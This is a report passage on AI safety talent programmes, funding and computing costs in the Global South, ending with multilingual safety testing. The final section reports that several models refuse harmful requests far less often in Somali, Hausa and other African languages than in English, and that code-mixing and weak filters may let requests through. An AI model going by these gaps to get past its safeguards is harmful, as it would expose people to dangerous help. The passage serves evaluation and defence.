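The hubs differed in other ways. The New Delhi event page, Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026), lists one day at the Indian Institute of Technology, whereas Bogotá's participants had a house for the whole weekend. The organisers in Da Nang, Vietnam, offered computing credits, according to their own *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* page. Bogotá had none, and its internet connection was so poor that people used their own mobile data. Because the hubs differed in so many ways, the rankings can't show which differences helped.

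The judging may have been stricter in some places than in others. According to the Bengaluru page for the *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, judges would come from organisations in the participants' own region. Almost all the judges Gelves recruited were Colombian or based in Colombia. If they scored mainly Colombian projects and were more generous than judges elsewhere, Bogotá's rankings would be too high unless Apart corrected for the difference.

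Prizes are an even worse basis for comparison because Apart allotted them by region. Latin America had three winning places, Asia-Pacific two and Africa one, or one place for every 15 hub-city projects in Latin America, 26 in Asia and 32 in Africa. Da Nang's only project ranked in the top 5% overall but received neither a prize nor an honourable mention. Colombian teams took all three Latin American places, beating their regional rivals, but they did not compete with Indian or South African teams for those prizes.

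Teams do not seem to need a physical hub to do good work. Four of the six winning teams were outside the 17 hub cities, including one in Cali, Colombia. Teams outside those cities also produced about half of the projects in the top 5%. Of the 118 projects from hub cities other than Bogotá, 24 ranked in the top fifth, which is almost exactly the average rate. Hubs may still help people find collaborators, and most of the participants who answered Bogotá's hub survey said the venue was part of why the weekend worked.

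### Remote fellowships

Most research takes longer than a weekend hackathon. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches people with experienced researchers for three months. Participants work online for five to 20 hours a week, so they can keep a job or a university place and don't need a visa. They don't need research experience, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, though many mentors want a technical or policy background. In spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

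Getting into programmes like SPAR has become difficult. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. One project had 249 applications and another had five. Applying to more projects gives people more chances, but those who do so may also be more determined or better prepared.

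In a later round in 2026, Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, about one in 12 applicants would get a place. Many of the additional applications were weaker, but the number of strong ones also rose. Online courses can easily grow to meet this demand, but each SPAR project needs a mentor, so many people who finish a course will probably go no further. Competition for in-person fellowships can be even stronger, as it was in Cape Town.

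Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) runs a smaller remote fellowship for Black researchers and professionals anywhere in the world. BASE's public figures don't include how many fellows live in the Global South. *Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) Fellowship* (Ogar, 2025) describes a 12-week, part-time programme from April to July 2026. Applicants had to pass a review and then a coding or work test before a mentor could choose them.

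BASE planned four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of research with a mentor. More than 400 people registered interest before applications opened. It also ran a reading group twice a week, with one session timed for West and East Africa, which matters when most mentors live in California or Britain.

The first fellowship trained 20 people. Before it started, BASE aimed for at least 80% of fellows to finish, 70% to complete a project and publish something about it, and 60% to move on to another fellowship, a job or a similar opportunity. Comparing results with these targets would show where fellows drop out. A second round opened for autumn 2026, according to Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026).

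BASE also teaches a 12-week online course based on ARENA, a demanding curriculum in technical AI safety. *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* lists dropout as a main risk, because participants may struggle with the pace, the programming or setting up their computers. BASE planned to add weekend sessions from February at FAR Labs, an office in Berkeley, but anyone in Accra would still have to learn online.

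### Publications and paid work

SPAR says that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints, but Kairos's figures suggest a lower share, at least in the short term. By autumn 2025, Kairos had counted more than 50 publications and more than 800 people supported through SPAR. Projects that autumn had about four people each. At that size, 800 people would have worked on roughly 200 projects, and about a quarter of those would have led to a publication if none had more than one. Kairos may not have counted every preprint, and some teams were probably still writing.

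Even people with a publication face strong competition for jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and with seven people who run organisations or help them recruit. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

Some employers also set in-person work tests that last several days. Candidates who live far from the hubs have to arrange travel and perhaps a visa before they know whether they will get the job. Some interviewers asked whether candidates had attended the field's events or knew its vocabulary. The interviews weren't specifically about the Global South, but these practices would put a researcher in Dhaka at a disadvantage compared with one in London.

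Employers may not need many more junior researchers. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field had a greater shortage of generalists, people who can run projects and organisations, than of researchers. If so, someone who has learned to organise a hackathon in Bogotá or Mérida may be more in demand than its participants.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 72 of the 647 people it covered (11%) went on to another fellowship instead of a job. Among people from Apart's own fellowship, nine of 52 (17%) did. A second fellowship can give someone time to finish a paper or change subject, but it can also be a sign that they couldn't find work.

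The move into full-time work may also be where remote programmes are weakest. Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best method it knows for persuading people who already understand AI safety to change careers, so it has planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026.

### What happens to participants later

After the Bogotá hackathon, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey (88%) said they were actively trying to enter AI safety, and one more already worked in it. The survey measured intentions soon after an exciting weekend. Another 17 attendees did not answer, and they may have been less enthusiastic. If none of them was trying to enter the field, the share among all 33 attendees would be 42%.

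Nine of the 16 said that they were continuing their project or starting related work. In Mexico, only one of 19 projects won its team a place in Apart's fellowship. It examined how a medium-sized country can protect its sovereignty through AI regulation.

In *2022 AI alignment course impact*, BlueDot Impact followed its participants for longer. It estimated that only 18 of the 342 people offered places on a 2022 course worked on AI safety at the start. Two years later, staff searched the participants' online profiles and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 (36%) were working on it roughly full-time.

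BlueDot found that 85 of the 105 new entrants had already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and it believes the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course. Those 20 were about 6% of the people offered a place. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost around £7,500 for each of the 20.

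This is better evidence than a survey of intentions, but some of the 20 might have changed careers without the course, since interest in AI grew rapidly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. BlueDot also didn't report where the 123 people lived, and a beginner in Kampala, with no AI safety employer nearby, might have been less likely to find a job than one in Cambridge.

More recently, Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after one of its programmes, counting only organisations that met a high standard. SPAR alone had supported more than 800 people by autumn 2025, so fewer than one in ten participants seem to have taken such a job. Many had joined too recently to have found one, or were still students.

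*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a much higher estimate, that about 80% of the people in its sample now work in AI safety. But the estimate is based on quick judgments from LinkedIn profiles, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The fellowships also choose people who are almost ready for a job, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens to beginners.

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, described in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding among their four most important career influences. Most respondents already worked in the field or seemed likely to enter it. Such a sample would not normally include people who took a course in Lima or Nairobi and then gave up, so the survey can't measure how often the programmes fail.

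### What a study with a comparison group would need

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes, including BlueDot, SPAR, Apart Research and MATS. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had defined its measures of success before a round began.

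Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. If a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, applicants with 69 and 71 are probably very similar. If those with 71 are much more likely to work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is the most likely reason.

A programme would need to have kept its application scores and to decide in advance what counts as success. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring success by full-time work in AI safety after 18 months, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find much of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings rather than through a survey. But applicants gave their details to get a place, so programmes should ask for consent or have another sound legal basis for using them for this purpose.

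The study would also need enough people. If 30% of rejected applicants and 50% of accepted ones ended up in the field, a simple comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would take far more people. The Bogotá hub had only 33 participants, so several hubs or programmes would have to combine their data. SPAR is large enough on its own, but it has no single cut-off score because each mentor chooses participants separately. It could instead compare applicants shortlisted by the same mentor, since SPAR says the difference between accepted and rejected applicants can be small.

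Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, replied that his programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. A study could test that too by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, objected that comparing borderline applicants doesn't measure a programme's effect on its best participants, and the top three may achieve more than all the others combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible in London or Berkeley but less so in Lusaka, where even an exceptional student may have no other way to meet a safety researcher.

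A study of the Global South would also have to record where people lived when they applied and afterwards. If a Colombian participant takes a job in London, the field gains a researcher, but newcomers in Bogotá lose a possible mentor. The study should also check whether rejected applicants joined another programme. If most of the people a hackathon turned away joined SPAR, the hackathon could look useless even if it helped its participants.

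Even then, a job for one person may mean that an equally good candidate missed out. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers who else they considered and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. That matters most for jobs with hundreds of applicants.

ML4Good published its own assessment after reading the audit and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next round. Gelves turned away about 120 applicants in June 2026, so a comparison in Bogotá after 18 months could take place in December 2027. But he deliberately chose people who already knew about AI safety, so only the rejected applicants with similar preparation would make a fair comparison.

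## How do funding and computing power limit the research?

The better-known groups in the Global South have found a few thousand dollars for a course or a hackathon, and a few hundred for computing. Funding for multi-year salaries is much harder to find. Most money for work on catastrophic risk comes from a handful of donors in the United States and Europe, and very little of it goes directly to groups in the Global South.

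### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave the field about $400 million through 226 grants in 2025, around 70% of the roughly $554 million given by all the funders in the digest. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

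The 2026 map's estimate of roughly $800,000 from this funder for Latin America is too low. The two Open Philanthropy grants to Condor Camp alone came to about $954,000. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* lists another $110,000 for AI policy work in the European Union and Latin America, and BAISH lists $12,500 from a fund for university group organisers. These grants total about $1.08 million, a third more than the estimate. The true figure is higher because Coefficient Giving also supported the AISAR scholarship in Buenos Aires with an amount that BAISH doesn't give.

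Almost 90% of that money went to Condor Camp, which has since closed. In two years it ran three camps for Brazilian students, one for students from across Latin America and some shorter programmes, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*. So the region's main funder of AI safety spent most of its identifiable money there on short events for students and little on permanent research posts.

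The African total is smaller. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 to ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, for a research fellowship for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. AI Safety South Africa reported on Manifund that it had received $117,000 from the same funder for general costs. These and the Latin American grants total about $1.49 million over several years, less than 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. One Open Philanthropy grant for safety researchers' computing at the University of California, Berkeley, was worth $2.59 million.

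These totals leave out money that reaches the Global South indirectly. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot Impact, whose free courses are open to people in Nairobi and Manila but don't pay them to do research.

How funders find applicants may be part of the problem. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications. That probably favours people its staff already know or can easily meet. Manifund, where anyone can post a project, is more open but much smaller. It gave about $6 million in 2025 through 234 grants, an average of roughly $26,000.

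#### Other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, has made some of the largest recent grants. In 2025 it asked 12 evaluators to estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn then decided how much to rely on each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $369,000 for ILINA, about 1% of the $34.33 million total, and $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

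Some evaluators specialised in fairness or freedom. The fairness group recommended $79,000 for ILINA and the main group recommended $203,000, with the rest based on an average of everyone's ratings. ILINA therefore appealed to evaluators with and without a focus on fairness.

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025. It made 27 grants and focuses on academic research. This focus suits universities that already employ safety researchers, but few universities in the Global South do.

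National governments pay for some safety research in the broad sense, and India's 13 official projects are the clearest example. In Latin America, the 2026 map found no budget specifically for safety at five research councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico. Safety researchers can still win general AI grants, such as the doctoral fellowship in Buenos Aires on measuring models' confidence.

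Development money is more plentiful, but most of it is for other purposes. Canada and Britain fund the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, whose research themes are disinformation and gender-based violence. The Gates Foundation's *Axum Earth South Africa PTY LTD* (2024) records $1.39 million for a Johannesburg company to set up a Global South "community of practice" for people who build and use AI. That 11-month grant almost equalled the total of the Coefficient Giving grants to Latin America and Africa counted above.

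Coefficient Giving has a larger budget for work on AI in poor countries than for AI safety there. In 2026 it invited proposals on how advanced AI could affect health and incomes, especially among the world's poorest people, and expected to spend $10 million to $30 million. The *Request for Proposals* lists possible projects such as tracking AI's effects on call centre jobs or redesigning tax systems for when people earn less from work. It explicitly leaves catastrophic risks to another of the organisation's funds. A Kenyan economist could apply to study job losses, but anyone in Kenya who wants to test whether models hide their abilities would have to compete for other funding with applicants from Berkeley and London.

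### What a grant buys

Programmes in the Global South vary widely in how much they spend per person, though they are often described as cheap. The table compares five of them.

| Payment | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Average BlueDot rapid grant | about $650 | Usually computing or model use for one project |
| AISAR scholarship, Buenos Aires | $3,600 | Six months' stipend for 20 hours a week; computing is extra |
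| ILINA junior fellowship, Nairobi | $12,000 | One fellow's stipend; travel is extra |
| Senior post at BAISH (proposed) | $18,000 | Six months' full-time pay |
| Cooperative AI fellowship, Cape Town | about $20,500 | All the costs of one fellow for three months |

BlueDot Impact made 77 rapid grants in a few months, worth just over $50,000 in total. Most went to people who had taken or taught its courses and needed a few hundred dollars to test models, train small ones or repeat earlier research. It has since raised the maximum to $10,000 and aims to decide on applications within about five working days. The grants are open to its community anywhere, so they are a practical source of project money for a student in Accra who has a laptop, although they don't cover her rent while she finishes the work.

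ILINA's $12,000 stipend is meant to solve that problem. In its appeal on Manifund, the group said it wanted to pay about as much as other fellowships on catastrophic risk. A good stipend matters most to graduates who support their families and might otherwise take a job at a bank or software company. The appeal still had $79,950 to raise, which would cover six stipends and leave about $8,000 for travel.

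The Cape Town figure is higher mainly because it includes every cost. The stipend is 46% of the total, or about $9,400. Housing is 10%, research managers' salaries are 9%, and computing is 2%, or $410 per fellow. The organisers set aside four times as much as for computing, 8%, for a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages grants for a smaller group. ILINA also relies on one, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in California. Such fees are a normal cost of receiving foreign donations, but they most affect groups that have no legal body of their own to accept the money.

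The money spent on one Cape Town place could pay nearly six AISAR scholars for half a year. The costs aren't directly comparable, because AISAR's stipend excludes staff, housing and travel, and its scholars are local students who work part-time. The Cape Town programme flew in researchers who could have gone to Berkeley, so it had to offer them a reasonable alternative. Which programme uses money better depends on how many of each group are still doing research a few years later, and neither has run long enough for us to know.

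### Depending on a few foreign donors

The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed how quickly this money can disappear. The field has more donors now, but some of them get their money from the same sources. BAISH, for instance, lists grants from Coefficient Giving, BlueDot, the student-group funder Kairos and a new programme called grantmaking.ai. BlueDot gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, which depends mainly on one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. If they changed their minds about AI safety, BAISH could lose two of its four funders.

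A new fund doesn't necessarily bring new donors. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all existing AI safety donors. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, which is about the right size for most groups in the Global South. In 2026 it was reorganising and warned that payments might be late.

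The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to make its grantees less dependent on it. More than a quarter of the money it recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which it pays only if a group raises money elsewhere. A group in Nairobi may struggle to collect its match because it can't approach other wealthy donors nearby as easily as a group in San Francisco can. ILINA's grant had no such condition, and the fund awarded $210,000 of it before the evaluators finished their work. Early payments like this help groups that can't wait months for a funding decision.

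Total funding is growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that in 2026 Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion on AI safety and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, will spend $250 million. This growth makes another sudden collapse less likely to leave every group without money. It could also create a new kind of dependence, since the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its large stake in an AI company.

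#### Suspicion of an imported agenda

Foreign funding can also make a local group look like an outsider. The 2026 map of Latin America argues that local institutions have good reason to be wary when American donors with ties to effective altruism pay for nearly every safety programme. A university that suspects a group of promoting its donors' ideas is less likely to give it an office or a permanent post, and without those the group stays dependent on the same donors.

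Open Philanthropy described Abungu's fellowship as "focused on effective altruism and longtermism", and Condor Camp as a place to discuss existential risk. Those were the donor's interests, and a Kenyan or Brazilian professor could fairly ask whether local researchers would have chosen them. But both grants went to people who had decided to do this work, and the donor's descriptions don't show what the students chose to study.

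Rejecting an agenda because its funding is foreign would mean rejecting much of the work on deployment harm too. The African Hub depends on the Canadian and British governments, and many digital rights groups depend on American and European foundations. A fairer test is whether a group could turn down a funder's preferred topic and survive. Hardly any of the groups described here could do that now, which is a good reason for them to look for local money even if their current donors never interfere.

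The Cape Town group has gone furthest in finding donors unconnected to effective altruism. It got a $134,000 research grant from the UK AI Security Institute, slightly more than it had received from Open Philanthropy. The group won the grant in competition on the strength of its technical work, though the money is still foreign.

### Is the shortage one of money or of time?

The organiser of Bogotá's hackathon hub concluded that a lack of time, rather than of talent or money, had limited his work. He had a full-time job and did everything else in the evenings and at weekends. After the hackathon, participants wanted to continue, but nobody had enough free time to help them.

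He is right that another $3,000 for food and a venue would have made little difference. But a salary could have paid for the time, and he asks donors for one in the same account. Donors were willing to pay for the event, but there was no budget for the work that should follow it. At the $3,000 a month that BAISH proposes to pay senior staff, a year of full-time work would cost $36,000, as much as ten hackathons like his.

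BAISH, in Buenos Aires, lists $33,500 in grants from Kairos, BlueDot and Coefficient Giving, which is more than the $27,000 it needs to employ one and a half people for six months. But it can't spend those grants on salaries, so it could more easily pay for another eight course cohorts than for one person to run them. It also lists a $27,000 grant from grantmaking.ai, the same amount it needs for staff, but doesn't say whether the two are connected.

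Donors have reasons to prefer funding events over salaries. A hackathon has a fixed price and date, and little is lost if it goes badly. A salary is a larger risk taken on one person, and ending it after six months can seriously harm someone who has left a secure job. BlueDot's maximum grant of $10,000 would pay a BAISH organiser for just over three months, so even the more flexible small grants are a poor basis for a career.

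Funding salaries wouldn't be enough on its own, because qualified people are also scarce. BAISH thinks that if its new posts fail, the most likely reason will be that it couldn't find the right people. It had only one candidate in mind when it wrote its appeal. If no senior researchers live in Bogotá or Buenos Aires, offering a salary there won't produce one, though someone working abroad might return for it.

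These groups mostly lack multi-year funding for general costs, including staff. AI Safety South Africa is the best example of what such a grant might do. It received $117,000 for general costs, then won the British research grant and ran a fellowship for ten people. We can't tell from one case whether the general grant led to this success, especially since Hyams and his colleagues may have been unusually good at raising money.

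Even that fellowship lacked secure funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000, originally on the condition that the organisers raise another $35,000. They had raised $30,000 when they published their appeal, and hoped the foundation would drop the condition. Ten places at the advertised price would have cost about $205,000, so even with the pledge they were roughly $75,000 short. Staff who spend months raising money like this have less time for research.

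### How much computing does a safety study need?

Modern AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are expensive to buy but can be rented by the hour over the internet. How much computing power a researcher needs depends on what she wants to do with a model.

In the simplest studies, researchers only ask a commercial model questions. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the researchers need just a laptop, an internet connection and a way to pay. The price depends on how much text the model reads and writes. The number of questions grows quickly. The debate study in Buenos Aires needed 6,000 answers before any debate began, which would cost $60 at one cent per answer. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers might cost ten times as much.

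To examine a model's internals, researchers have to load its parameters into GPU memory, so they need an open-weight model. Each parameter normally takes two bytes. A small model with eight billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A model with a trillion parameters takes 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Researchers can compress a model to save memory, but this slightly changes the internals they are trying to study.

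Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, takes more memory than running it because the computer must also store how each parameter should change. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for a small model with 8 billion parameters. Another technique uses less memory by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of added ones, so the same model can be fine-tuned on a single GPU.

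Training a model from scratch is far more expensive. It takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. For eight billion parameters and ten trillion tokens, that is 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. A data-centre GPU that manages 400 trillion a second would need about 333,000 hours, so 500 of them would take about four weeks.

#### A worked example

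Suppose a researcher in Buenos Aires wants to know which kinds of training data make a small open-weight model more willing to help with harmful requests. She fine-tunes 30 versions of the model for four hours each on one rented GPU, 120 hours in total. GPU prices vary by supplier and month, but at an assumed $3 an hour, she would pay $360.

The $360 is 60% of an AISAR scholar's monthly stipend of $600, so she could hardly pay it herself. It is 12% of a month's pay in one of BAISH's proposed senior posts. An average BlueDot grant would cover it, and so would the $410 for computing in a Cape Town fellow's budget. But experiments rarely work the first time. If she had to run the whole set four times, she would spend $1,440, which is more than two months of her stipend and more than either the BlueDot grant or the Cape Town computing budget would cover.

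At the same price, training the small model from scratch would cost about $1 million, or almost 28 years of the senior salary. No independent group in the Global South could pay for that. But much smaller models are enough to study some questions about how training shapes behaviour. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens of text would take only about an hour on one GPU.

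The price of computing therefore doesn't prevent most of the research these groups now do, but it may well affect which research they choose. The small computing budget in Cape Town could mean that the fellows needed little, or that they and their mentors avoided projects they couldn't afford. A researcher with access to Berkeley's $2.59 million in computing can check whether a result holds on a much larger model, while one in Nairobi usually has to leave that to somebody else.

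### Access to new models and public computing

Researchers who use commercial models face obstacles besides price. They see only a model's answers, and can't inspect its internals or remove its safeguards to see what it could do without them. The developer may also withdraw the model halfway through a study. If researchers ask the model for dangerous information as a test, the developer may mistake them for criminals and close their accounts.

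Developers sometimes give outside testers special access to their models, often before release, but Philip Thigo has pointed out that researchers in the Global South seldom get it. This limits research on catastrophic risk more than research on deployment harm. A Kenyan team can test a lending tool that a local bank already uses, but the most dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Money alone can't buy access to those models, and a small group has little else to offer a developer.

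Public computing schemes could help with studies of open-weight models. The University of Cape Town says the African Compute Initiative is adding GPUs so that researchers can study AI safety and build tools for local needs. Public schemes rarely name safety research as a purpose. The university doesn't give the number of GPUs or say who may use them in its description, so it is too early to assume that the scheme will help the Cape Town groups, let alone researchers elsewhere in Africa.

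India subsidises GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for the 13 official safety projects. The safety researchers most likely to benefit are the teams on those projects, especially those that alter or train models, such as the machine unlearning team at IIT Jodhpur. It is unclear how many of them use the subsidised GPUs, or whether independent groups such as AI Safety India can get time on them. If a subsidy cut the price by two-thirds, the fine-tuning experiment above would cost $120 instead of $360. That would help a student, but she would still need an income while she did the work.

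## What does the dominance of English do to researchers and to safety testing?

AI safety researchers need English as well as money and computing power. The best-known courses, forums, fellowships and conferences use it, which slows down people who learned it as a second language. Developers also do most of their safety training and testing in English, so their models may respond less safely in other languages. This gap has become small in some recent commercial models but is still wide in the small open-weight models that researchers with little money rely on.

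### What English costs researchers

BAISH teaches its introductory course in Buenos Aires, but students need good English to join. This requirement excludes some people before anyone has seen how well they can reason or program.

The best measurements of how English disadvantages non-native speakers in research come from environmental science. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda et al., 2023) surveyed 908 researchers in eight countries, including Bangladesh, Bolivia, Nepal and Nigeria. Early in their careers, researchers from countries with moderate English skills needed about 47% more time than native speakers to read a paper, and those from countries with low skills needed about 91% more. A reading list that takes a native speaker 30 hours would take these two groups about 44 and 57 hours, respectively.

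Non-native speakers were also about two and a half times as likely as native speakers to say that a journal had rejected a paper because of its English. Many avoided giving talks in English. These figures are self-reported, and an AI safety blog post may be easier or harder to read than an ecology paper.

English is a smaller obstacle where universities teach in it, as they do in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and India. It is a bigger obstacle in Latin America, in French- and Portuguese-speaking Africa, and in countries such as Vietnam and Indonesia. But language doesn't seem to be the main thing holding the field back, and fluent English isn't enough to build a community. BAISH, in Buenos Aires, attracts several times as many people to its social events as AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, drew to its end-of-year meeting, though the two cities differ in other ways.

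People can easily mistake unfamiliarity with the field's ideas or a lack of contacts for a language problem. An engineer in Lagos may speak fluent English and still never have heard of interpretability, or met anyone who could recommend her for a fellowship. A mentor or a local group could help her, but a translator couldn't.

Spanish uses one word, "seguridad", for both safety and security, and Portuguese uses "segurança" in the same way. An official in Lima who hears about "seguridad de la IA" may reasonably think it means protection from hackers, so even a correct translation needs an explanation.

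### Translated material and AI translation

Popular books have reached other languages first. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which introduced many people to the risks of advanced AI, is available in Spanish and Portuguese. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales writes in Spanish for officials, and AI Safety México has adapted courses for Mexican students. But nearly all new experimental papers are still in English.

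AI translation has made the dominance of English much less of a problem for speakers of Spanish and Portuguese. A student in Bogotá can have a model translate a paper in minutes and correct the English in her own draft, at little or no cost. Amano and colleagues collected their survey answers before ChatGPT appeared, so their figures probably overstate how hard it is for her to read and write in English now. AI helps less in a seminar or a job interview, where people have to respond at once.

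Speakers of African languages get less help from language models. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to prompts in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. Another model scored the quality of the language in each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 86 out of 100 in the African languages and 99 in English. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 69 and 93, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, averaged 8 and 74. The test didn't cover translation, but a model that can't write a coherent answer in Wolof is unlikely to translate a research paper into it well.

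### Why safety training in English may not carry over

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it in English. Developers then use examples of good and bad responses to train it to decline harmful requests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), this second stage rarely uses languages other than English, and when it does, it uses only a handful that have plenty of digital text. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

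To decline a harmful request in Hausa, a model has to understand the request, connect it with a kind of harm it learned about mostly in English, and write a clear refusal in Hausa. It can make that connection if it represents the same idea similarly in English and the language of the request. This is more likely for Spanish than for Hausa because Spanish has more training text.

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Hausa, it may have been trained on too little Hausa to recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm but have been trained on too few refusals in Hausa. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing how much of each language was used at each stage of training. Developers seldom publish those details.

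Failures in other languages may also come from the filters that many companies add to check requests and answers. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both are responsible. Azime and colleagues tested whether open filters could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in African languages. Nearly half scored about 53 out of 100 or lower on a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms. Some mostly let harmful requests through, while others mostly blocked harmless ones. Companies' private filters may perform better.

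Code-mixing is another difficulty. Someone in Delhi may begin a sentence in Hindi and finish it in English, and a model's safety training probably included few sentences like that. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in either language may therefore fail when a person mixes the two.

### How refusal rates differ between languages

The widest gaps are in small, older models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four open-weight models 100 harmful prompts in English and 100 in Somali. *LSR* (2026) tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English and four West African languages. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

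| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | Somali 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | Somali 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | Somali 7% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | Somali 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 90% | Yoruba 55%, Igbo 50%, Hausa 40%, Igala 35% (all approximate) |

The Gemini figures come from only 14 prompts per language. Three prompts would account for the whole gap between Yoruba and Igala, so the order of the four languages means little. The drop from English is large enough to take more seriously.

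A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model gave dangerous help the rest of the time. Llama 3.1 8B refused 7% of the Somali prompts, but some of its other answers may have been nonsense. The same model scored badly for language quality in AfriGuard, though Somali isn't one of the ten languages AfriGuard covers.

Garbled answers can also make a model look safer than it is. Azime and colleagues found many cases in which a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was incomplete or made no sense. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would record these failures as safe behavior. A later version of the model that wrote better Hausa might help with the same requests.

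#### Which gaps have narrowed

Some gaps between languages are small in recent commercial models. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine language configurations, some using Spanish or Chinese. Spanish and Chinese have far more digital text than Yoruba or Somali, so they are an easier test.

AfriGuard is a harder safety test. More than half of the team behind it belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. The team used a language model to draft realistic situations for each country, and native speakers checked whether these were plausible and fitted the local culture. Each situation was the basis for two harmless and two harmful requests, so a model couldn't do well just by reacting to a sensitive topic. Native speakers then reviewed machine translations of the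 requests.

The next table shows how well six models handled risk in their answers. The scores run from 0 to 100 and cover more than refusals, so they aren't comparable with the percentages above.

| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 22.3 |
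| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate was 35 to 55 percentage points lower in West African languages than in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash has a gap of about five points, but the two tests measured different things, so the results suggest progress without showing how much. Small open-weight models are still far behind, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5 4B. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, does better but still has a gap of 22 points.

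One reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the scoring, is from the same family as the top model, and language models sometimes give higher scores to answers from models in their own family. The team also had people check a sample of the scores.

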